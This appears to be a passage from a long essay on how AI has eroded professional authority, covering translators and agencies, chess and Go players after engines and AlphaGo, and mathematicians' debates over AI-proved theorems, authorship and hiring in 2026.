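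Since then, slower growth has turned into decline. The Financial Times reports that translators' share of American employment has fallen by almost 20 per cent from its peak, and that for the first time their typical wages are consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures cover only employees. Freelancers have probably fared worse, since they have no long-term contracts. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that found a similar drop in online writing and translation work. Some freelancers left, but demand fell faster, so those who remained faced more competition for each job.

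Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) surveyed 216 British freelance translators in October 2023 for *Love's labour's found?* and found that their earnings were already low. Adjusted to full-time hours, their median profit was £28,125 a year, below the £29,500 median salary for British workers without a degree, even though more than nine in ten of the translators had one. Most still found the work fulfilling, which Penet and colleagues regard as a risk because it can hide how insecure the work has become.

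Bowker and Rodrigues note that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has announced that it will cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030. Mao and Zheng heard about a large internet company that had closed its translation department and automated the work. The Financial Times found that more companies were dropping post-editing because they were satisfied with the machine output. In those companies, the translator's role and title have disappeared rather than become ceremonial.

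Cheaper translation also benefits many people who could never have paid for a human translator. But it is cheaper partly because agencies need fewer hours of skilled work, or pay less per hour.

### Whether AI or the agencies took the authority away

Agencies decide whether to use machine translation, which segments translators cannot edit, and what to pay. Translators' loss of authority may therefore be due more to the agencies than to AI. If so, translators who can decide for themselves how to use the same technology should still have most of their authority.

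There is some evidence that translators have kept control over the technology they use. Jiménez-Crespo surveyed 50 professional translators in the United States in mid-2024, most of them freelancers. They rated their control over translation technology at 76 out of 100 and their autonomy at 73. Several said they kept this autonomy by turning down jobs that required a particular tool, or by working for direct clients, who did not mind which software the translator used. One wrote that multinational agencies and clients increasingly dictated the technology, and only direct clients left the choice to the translator.

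The same translators expected their control to fall to 47 once AI became more common. When Jiménez-Crespo asked who would have it instead, they mainly named other people, such as developers, technology companies, agencies and clients. They most feared losing the work of writing the first draft. One wrote, "Autonomy is me creating the translation."

Jiménez-Crespo and Rodríguez (2025), in *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, also found that translators' worries about AI still centred on familiar complaints about post-editing. They suggest this was partly because few translators had yet used newer AI systems, so the balance of complaints may have changed since.

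The British evidence is similar. Four in five of the freelancers in Penet and colleagues' survey said they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates. Of 71 negative comments about income, 33 cited a shrinking market and 15 blamed agencies' exploitative practices and pressure on prices. Only five comments on the question explicitly mentioned technology.

This last figure probably understates AI's importance. Better machine translation is one reason the market for human translation has shrunk, and Penet and colleagues attribute much of the decline to technology. One respondent, whose workload had plummeted, called the drop a direct consequence of neural machine translation, which came into wide use around 2016. Agencies had wanted lower prices long before then, but they could pay $1.50 for work that had cost $5 only once the machine's draft was good enough to be worth correcting.

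The comparison between agencies and direct clients also has a weakness. Translators with direct clients may be more experienced or better at selling their services, so they might have kept more control even if they had worked for agencies. An agency could run a better test by keeping the same AI but paying half of its post-editors by the hour. If those translators then rewrote more of the draft and felt more in control, even though they still started from sentences written by somebody else's software, how they were paid would explain at least part of the loss of control.

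Agencies' pricing and rules therefore explain much of translators' loss of control over their work, and an agency could restore some of that control while still using AI. Pricing and rules explain less of the fall in employment, because even a direct client who leaves every choice to the translator can decide that a free machine translation is good enough.

### What a translator's seal attests

Officials need a person to vouch for translations of some documents, such as birth certificates, diplomas and court papers. Three related terms are easily confused. A *certified translator* is a person with a professional qualification. In Quebec, only members of the professional order may use the title, but others may still translate. A *certified translation* comes with a signed statement that it is accurate. A *sworn translation* is made by someone whom a court or government has authorised to make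 official translations, and usually carries that person's stamp.

The legal effect of a translator's certification depends on the country. American immigration rules require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must state that it is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate from that language. Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can ask for a translation by an authorised translator. If the translator certifies that the translation is correct and complete, the court treats it as such unless a party proves otherwise.

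The American statement covers the finished translation and the translator's competence, not who or what wrote the first draft, so a translator who has compared every line of a machine's version with the original can sign it honestly. The German rule is less clear, because it requires a translation that the authorised translator has prepared, and lawyers could argue about whether correcting a draft counts as preparing one. California's law on insurance refusals requires the doctor to review and consider the patient's records, whereas a translator's certificate does not normally describe how the translator checked the text.

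This matters because the official who receives the document often cannot read the original. Suppose a German birth certificate gives the date as 03.04.1990, which means 3 April, and the machine's draft turns it into March 4. The English reads well, so an American official has no reason to doubt it. A translator who looks at the original will correct the date in seconds. One who reads only the English will probably miss the error, but the signature and stamp will look the same. If the draft contains no mistakes, a translator who never opened the original will still have signed a true statement, but without grounds for it.

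Confidentiality may slow the use of AI for such documents. It was the main reason translators gave Mao and Zheng for not using generative AI, and two agency translators had adopted it only after their agencies installed secure local servers. When translators do use it, the official can still learn from the seal who is responsible for errors. That is valuable in itself, and the interviewee who chose the word "scapegoats" seems to have had this responsibility in mind. The amount of checking behind the seal depends on how long the translator spent with the original, and an agency that pays half the usual rate for correcting a machine's draft is paying for less of that time.

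## Chess and Go players after machines became stronger

Computers have been stronger than the best chess players for about twenty years, and stronger than the best Go players for about ten. People still play both games professionally, and in tournaments they choose every move themselves because the rules forbid outside help. Their role is therefore not ceremonial, but they are no longer the final authority on which move is best.

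A player can keep the power to decide his or her own moves while losing the authority to settle what counts as a good move. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example of that authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. The move vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. A professional today would check such a verdict with a program.

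### From Deep Blue to the evaluation bar

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its play in the second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

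Deep Blue was never on sale, so players could not consult it. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) traced the strength of the programs that players could use. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, the best program reached 2712 in 2002, about Kasparov's level in 1985. By 2006 the best program had reached 2872, the rating that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, had in 2013 and 2019. The paper's own analysis used a version of Stockfish rated over 3550, about 700 points above Carlsen.

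The Elo system converts a rating gap *D* into the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

With a rating gap of 700 points, the human player's expected score is about 0.017 per game, or less than two points from 100 games. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so the gap is approximate, but no plausible correction would make a match competitive.

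For some years a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Kasparov promoted this kind of teamwork with a 1998 match in which both players consulted computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament for such teams. They finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The two amateurs were skilled at comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which to examine further. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

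Such a partnership helps only while the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 50 out of 1,000 positions, and its human partner corrects 20 of those moves but replaces 5 good ones with bad ones. The team makes 15 more good moves than the program would alone. If a better program chooses badly in only 4 positions, the partner can correct at most 4 moves, and the same 5 mistakes would make the team worse than the program alone. As programs improved, people had less to add. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use chess programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

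Engines have also changed what spectators know. Online broadcasts show an engine's score beside the board, usually as a bar that rises and falls. A score of +1.5 means White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. If a grandmaster playing White makes a move that drops the score from +0.3 to −2.1, a viewer who barely knows the rules can tell it was a blunder, perhaps before the opponent does.

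The score does not show what was wrong with the move, and its meaning depends on the position. Bilalić and colleagues point out that losing the equivalent of two pawns is serious in a balanced game but matters little in one that is already decided. Broadcasters therefore still employ strong players to explain the game. Like the seed sorters who learned to interpret the machine's images, these commentators have kept some authority by explaining the machine's answers.

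### Preparation, cheating and shuffled pieces

Professionals use engines at home to work out their openings and then memorise the results. A grandmaster may play the first 20 moves of a game from memory. The player gets no help during the game but is repeating moves found or confirmed with an engine weeks earlier.

It is less clear how much engines have improved the rest of their play. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million tournament moves from 1985 to 2021 with Stockfish's choices, leaving out the first ten moves of each game because players at this level know them so well. The sample covered each year's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65, and their opponents. The best players became more accurate from the mid to late 1990s until the early 2010s. The young players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet both became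 widely available, so it is hard to separate the effect of engines from that of better access to games and opponents. Engines based on neural networks, which arrived in the late 2010s, had no significant effect on the best players.

The record for youngest grandmaster also fell, from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002. This is consistent with players learning faster, though a single prodigy can set a record.

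Because a phone can now beat the world champion, tournaments have to ensure that players choose their own moves. Organisers ban phones, scan players for devices and sometimes delay the broadcast so that an accomplice cannot send moves in time. Investigators also check whether a player's moves match an engine's more closely than the player's rating would predict. Chess players may face a ban for relying on a program, whereas NaviHealth's case managers risked dismissal for straying too far from a program's forecasts.

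Suspicion of cheating can do damage even without proof. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, then 19, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board. An investigation for the international chess federation found no statistical evidence that he had, and the federation fined Carlsen for withdrawing without a valid reason.

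Memorised openings have made randomised starting positions more attractive. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces behind the pawns before each game, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. These rules allow 960 starting positions. Nobody can prepare deeply for them all, so players have to think for themselves from the first move. Carlsen helped to launch a professional tour for this form of chess. The format gives players back their authority over the opening moves, but an engine can evaluate a shuffled position as easily as any other, so viewers can still see who made a mistake.

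### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol's retirement

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play its 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

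Lee won the fourth game with a move that led AlphaGo to play badly. A year later a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He was describing a much greater loss of authority over knowledge of the game than a defeat by another person would have caused, because AlphaGo's play put centuries of human teaching in doubt.

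Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap (2019) that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", and Yonhap reported in its headline that he was retiring because he could not beat AI players. The rules still let him decide every move, and other people could still admire him, so his explanation is evidence that a person can keep authority over decisions and status but lose purpose. This explanation may be incomplete, since he had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association over its deductions from prize money.

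More recently Lee has described a different loss. In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), he says he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". His complaint resembles some mathematicians' claim that understanding is the real goal of their subject. Lee's reason for retiring was about who could win, while this complaint is about how people play. A player might therefore accept never beating a machine and still dislike learning from one.

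### Whether professionals now play better

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined over 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after KataGo's best move. The closer the two estimates were, the higher the professional's move scored on their index of decision quality.

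The researchers examined the first 60 moves of each game and identified the first move that created a sequence not found in earlier games in their records. The game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. A higher score meant that the players had left familiar sequences earlier.

Both measures rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo won its match and similar programs became available. Decision quality had changed comparatively little in the previous 66 years. A regression compared novel moves with other moves, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. In the table, the score for other moves before AI is set to zero.

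| Type of move | Decision quality before AI | Decision quality after AI |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, a professional who left the known paths usually paid for it. Afterwards, novel moves were nearly as good as the others.

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised KataGo's moves. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's first choice, they found a similar improvement in the rest. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had become unique by move 21. These results are good evidence that players were not just copying sequences, but players could still have imitated the program more loosely by learning what sort of move it favours and playing something similar.

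The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier study in which players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while South Korean players doing military service, who had no access, did not. This strengthens the case for AI as the cause, though military service may have interfered with their practice in other ways.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player who practices with AI, objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data of Shin and colleagues suggest only a minimal effect on human performance. The changes per move are small, and they concern only the first 60 moves of games that often last more than 200. Small improvements over many moves could still matter, but if both players have improved, neither will win more often as a result.

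Beheim also found a modest effect after studying 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, because Beheim's main measures use only the first two moves, and players can start in a familiar way and then do something new. It is evidence against the idea that AI replaced everything professionals knew. It also complicates the complaint that AI has made Go uniform, since the diversity of openings was lowest in 2012, four years before Lee's match.

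### Professional Go ten years after the match

Go professionals now spend hours a day playing against AI and analysing games with it, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News. It reports that Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top player, trains with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. Chinese fans call him "Shin-telligence", a pun on the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. People see his close agreement with AI as a sign of how well he has studied, whereas in chess unusually close agreement with an engine can prompt an investigation.

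In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a handicap of two extra stones in his favour, worth about 17 points at the start according to the same newspaper's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the other two by 4½ and 11½ points. *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a Korean business report, says that Shin blamed the first defeat on copying AI's way of playing and thought it more important to build the game in his own style. He needed a large head start, so his victory does not mean that people have caught up, but the match gave him an achievable goal against an opponent that Lee had called unbeatable.

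Lee thinks that AI has widened the gap between professionals because the best players use it best, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). This is surprising, since everybody can now consult the same excellent programs. But it is consistent with the opinion of an interviewee in Lantz's *go lives*, who considers Shin much more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess. Shin earned 250 million won and a luxury car from the three games against KataGo. If sponsors mainly want the very best players, a wider gap in skill would also widen the gap in income.

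The effect on teaching could be larger, because many professionals earn money from lessons. A student can now check a move with a free program that evaluates it more reliably than any professional could, so the teacher's verdict is no longer final. Teachers can still explain a move in words and notice when a student is losing heart, which the program does not do.

AI did not stop chess from becoming more popular. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though that figure includes many people who no longer play. Engines had been stronger than people for over fifteen years by then, so their superiority cannot explain the timing of the boom. The pandemic kept people at home, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* appeared in October 2020, and grandmasters attracted large audiences by streaming their games. Engine scores probably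 helped newcomers follow the broadcasts. Kasparov has said that AI has not hurt chess and that people remain interested in human players, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

Go's fortunes have been more mixed. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) says the game became even more popular in South Korea after his match, though he was writing for the website of Google, which owns AlphaGo. Myongji University, which had offered a degree in Go since 1997, stopped admitting students to the course from 2025. AI may not be the reason, because South Korea has fewer and fewer young people and the university was in financial trouble. In Japan, the number of people who play Go had been falling for decades before AlphaGo. Neither decline is good evidence that spectators lose interest once a machine plays better than people.

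### Why spectators differ from patients and borrowers

Chess and Go professionals have kept their work because spectators want to see people compete. In *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*, Jo (2026) reports that Lee told a forum of business leaders that "conviction, philosophy and narrative" belong only to humans. Narrative is a large part of why people watch tournaments, whether or not Lee is right about AI in general. A grandmaster's blunder under pressure can make a game more exciting, while few people watch two engines play a nearly perfect draw.

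Patients and borrowers mainly want a correct decision, though they may also want somebody to explain it or take responsibility for it. A patient does not benefit from the human drama when a radiologist overlooks a tumour. If software ever outperformed radiologists by as much as Stockfish outperforms Carlsen, a hospital could not justify letting radiologists decide alone by saying that people like to see humans do the work. It also could not ban the software, as the chess federation bans engines to keep tournaments fair, because patients would get worse diagnoses.

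## Mathematicians when AI proves the theorems

Research mathematicians are best known for proving theorems, which means showing by logical steps that a statement must be true. In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians still choose problems, check proofs and explain them to one another. But unlike chess players, they have no rule excluding machines and no paying audience.

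### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. As Pagel (2026) explains in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the last two were among seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Only one of the seven had been solved before 2026.

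According to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, the Riemann proof took about six weeks and is about 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Members of the Lean community ran the check independently, and the proof passed. A month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

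Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but to do so they need to read only the definitions behind it, not all 17 million lines. In the days after the announcement, nobody yet understood how the argument worked, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a version that people could follow.

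### Verifying, simplifying and clarifying

A result from the same week shows more exactly what people now contribute. Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 villages by cable and knows the cost of each possible cable. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links them all. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that always finds it in time proportional to the number of possible cables, without using random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. In his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

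The three authors still had a substantial role. If they had found a gap in the argument, they could have repaired it or abandoned the paper, whereas the German loan consultants had to announce whatever CleverLoan decided. Simplifying a proof can also make it useful to people who could never have followed the original. But the model supplied the ideas, for which mathematicians have traditionally received most of the credit.

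Some mathematicians add little to the AI-generated papers that carry their names. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). One respondent needed the results of an AI-generated paper but could not make sense of even its main theorem. Readers expect authors to be able to explain their work, but none of the paper's human authors could clarify much, and the respondent's own project stalled for several weeks.

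Another respondent had published a couple of papers that were mostly write-ups of proofs an AI had discovered. The respondent wrote that the results were nice and the papers looked good on a CV, "but I am not proud of them". Professors had several times sent a third respondent AI-generated proofs to check, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

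### Whose name goes on the paper

An author used to get credit for a paper's ideas and take responsibility for its text, and mathematicians now disagree about how to assign authorship when a model supplies the ideas. OpenAI listed only itself as author of its technical paper on the Erdős problem. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck defended this by arguing that the whole company had achieved the result, not just the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that Anthropic instead lists Claude as the author.

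The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. Most publishers also refuse to accept AI authors, following the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the mathematician Michael Harris replies that affirming "the humanity of authorship" is a political position and does not follow from the concept of an author.

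Readers learn something different from each practice. If somebody finds a gap in the spanning tree paper, three named people have to answer for it. Listing Claude shows where the ideas came from, but readers also need to know who will correct a mistake. Listing a company shows who is responsible but hides which people did the work and how much of it the model did. A statement of who did what would solve most of these problems if authors wrote it honestly. Quanta reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI. One of Brandenberger and colleagues' respondents doubted that people were truthful about how much they used it.

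### The medallists' case that problems are a means to an end

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Tao, one of the 25, also posted the declaration on his blog, and more than 7,200 people had signed it within five days.

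Solving a famous problem was a good proxy for understanding because it nearly always took a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until it could go into a textbook. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) gives a practical reason the profession came to prize such solutions: they are the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something both new and interesting.

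The medallists fear that AI will break the connection between solving a problem and learning from it. A company that races through a list of open problems can get the answers without anyone learning what mathematicians were meant to learn from them. It also uses up problems that professors might have given to students, who learn by working on them even when they fail. The signatories complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work properly. They think AI could deepen mathematical study, but say the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

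William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, had made much the same argument in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

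As a young man, Thurston proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but explained little of the thinking behind them. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they believed he was answering all its interesting questions. He thought plenty remained. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and that field flourished.

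This is one man's account of his own career, but it is closely relevant to the medallists' worry. People left foliations even though no machine was involved and the subject was not exhausted, so fast results can empty a field by making others feel unnecessary. The account also suggests that explaining the results well can prevent some of the damage. An AI company could explain its results too, but mathematicians who learned from them might have less hope of proving the next theorem first than those who learned from Thurston.

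Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes Thurston's view further and calls theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product". If that is right, AI has automated something mathematicians never really valued. That is hard to reconcile with the prizes and jobs they gave to the people who proved the most important theorems.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed that mathematics is in crisis but did not sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want to understand and use problems as the means. Gowers did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament.

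His objection weakens the medallists' claim to speak for the whole subject, but it makes the loss look worse for mathematicians who live for solving problems, because they have lost the chance to be first. Those who live for understanding can still get it from a machine's proof, with enough work. Gowers has had some experience of this loss. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and he writes that language models have removed one of the main motivations for that work by succeeding without any insight into how people prove theorems.

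Others welcome the change. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested. Some human-written proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now left to satellites without regret.

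The comparison with longitude is weak because a sailor only wants to know where the ship is, whereas the medallists want to know why a theorem is true. Nguyen's point about undigested theorems is better. One of Brandenberger and colleagues' respondents answers it by saying that mathematicians could usually find somebody who had worked through the argument and could explain it. With an AI's proof, there may be no such person until somebody studies it.

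Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen, DeepTech reports. He expects mathematics to become more like physics and chemistry, with machines producing answers first and people then looking for the mechanisms behind them and asking new questions. He thinks taste, the sense of which questions are worth studying, will be the hardest skill for machines to replace. András Juhász of Oxford admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but complains that his colleagues confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He would protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

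In a reply to the medallists' declaration, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for producing papers, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. He thinks the medallists wasted an opportunity to press for different rewards. The declaration says the profession must adapt, but it proposes no change to how departments hire or promote.

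These disagreements are partly about facts that nobody knows yet. Yau's picture will look more plausible if the people now working through the Riemann proof find ideas in it that help them elsewhere, but the medallists will have been right to worry if those people can confirm the proof and learn little from it.

### What early-career mathematicians said

Senior mathematicians with permanent jobs wrote most of the early statements. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed people without that security. About 85 per cent of the 268 respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, with some in Canada, India and Europe. Most worked in pure mathematics.

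Of the 266 people who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 186 (69.9 per cent) said it had decreased over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives figures for several other questions.

| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
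| Motivation for research as a result of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

DeepTech presents the first row as a fall in respondents' willingness to stay, but the question was about how likely they were to stay. A student who loves mathematics but expects no jobs would give the same answer as one who could get a job but no longer sees the point. Many respondents worried about jobs. One thought a university administrator would see $2,000 of AI use for a professor as a much cheaper choice than a $40,000 postdoc. The 70 per cent figure therefore cannot show how many people have lost their sense of purpose.

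The question on motivation comes closer, because it asked about the effect of AI. But the survey spread through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it without replying. Those who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal "temperature check" and warn that their opinions may have influenced it. They asked everyone only once, between 17 September and 8 October. Almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems, and all the answers came before the Riemann proof.

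Two other questions bear more directly on purpose, and the answers seem to conflict. Asked what they liked most about mathematics, respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, according to DeepTech. Solving problems came third. The medallists describe the purpose of mathematics in similar terms. Yet more than half of respondents would not want to stay if their main creative task became "proof digestion", which the survey defined as everything between the formal validation of a proof and the community's deep understanding of it, such as giving talks and writing surveys or textbooks.

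A career spent on understanding might not appeal even to mathematicians who love understanding. One respondent explained why by comparing an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. A person can cross it and test every plank without ever touching the rock of the valley or knowing why the bridge had to be there. On this view, people gain understanding by searching for a proof and running into dead ends, and gain much less when somebody hands them the result. Another respondent had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions, but missed the struggle.

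Some rejected proof digestion for practical reasons. One could not imagine anyone paying for it on a large scale and suspected that the people promoting it already had tenure. Others were more relaxed. One, who had found pushing the frontier forward exciting but never the main point, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Research on meaningful work may help explain these differences.

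A mathematician's age and position also seem to matter. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), an established mathematician who has used AI to prove new theorems calls it "a fantastic tool" "at this stage in my career". At the German bank, experienced consultants lost the most because newcomers could now do their job, but tenured mathematicians have less to fear because they earned their reputations before AI could write papers. Several younger respondents wondered how they could ever earn a reputation now.

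### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Hiring committees have long treated a list of good papers as evidence that a candidate can do mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help. This makes a list of papers much weaker evidence of a candidate's ability.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. The conference makes submissions public under the authors' names, and each must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November the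 public list contained 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the conference had received before.

The limit of five papers restrains the most prolific authors but does not test whether they understand their work. Publishing authors' names gives them a reason to be careful, because colleagues will remember a bad submission, though it may also lead reviewers to favour people they know. Only the video tests understanding directly. It requires more than California's law on insurance refusals, which does not require doctors to show that they have considered a patient's records. However, an author could rehearse an AI-written script, and the other authors need not appear.

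Live questions are harder to prepare for. An examiner could drop one assumption from a theorem and ask which step of the proof now fails, or ask why an obvious shorter route does not work. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire, and not to decide on papers alone. A group of theoretical computer science faculty has made a similar proposal, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). The group urges hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove much of the advantage of publishing dozens of AI-written papers.

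Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes measuring contribution instead of understanding. Assessors would give credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation, even if a person had done the rest by hand. The spanning tree paper's three authors would then get little credit for its main ideas, which seems fair. But a student who spent a year finding a proof unaided would also get no credit for it if a model could find the same proof, even though the student might have learned a great deal that an oral examination would reveal.

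Oral examinations take up experts' time and favour candidates who speak well under pressure. They also need an examiner who understands the paper. A department can usually find one for an ordinary result, but in late November it could not have found one for the Riemann proof.

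## Why employers and laws keep the human title

A role can survive after a machine takes over its decisions for five common reasons: official rules that require a person's signature, liability, clients' wish to deal with a person, the cost of dismissing staff, and useful tasks that remain. Signature rules protect radiologists, insurers' medical directors and sworn translators. Mathematicians have less protection because no law requires a person to prove a theorem, so their jobs depend on universities still finding them useful.

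### Five reasons to keep a person

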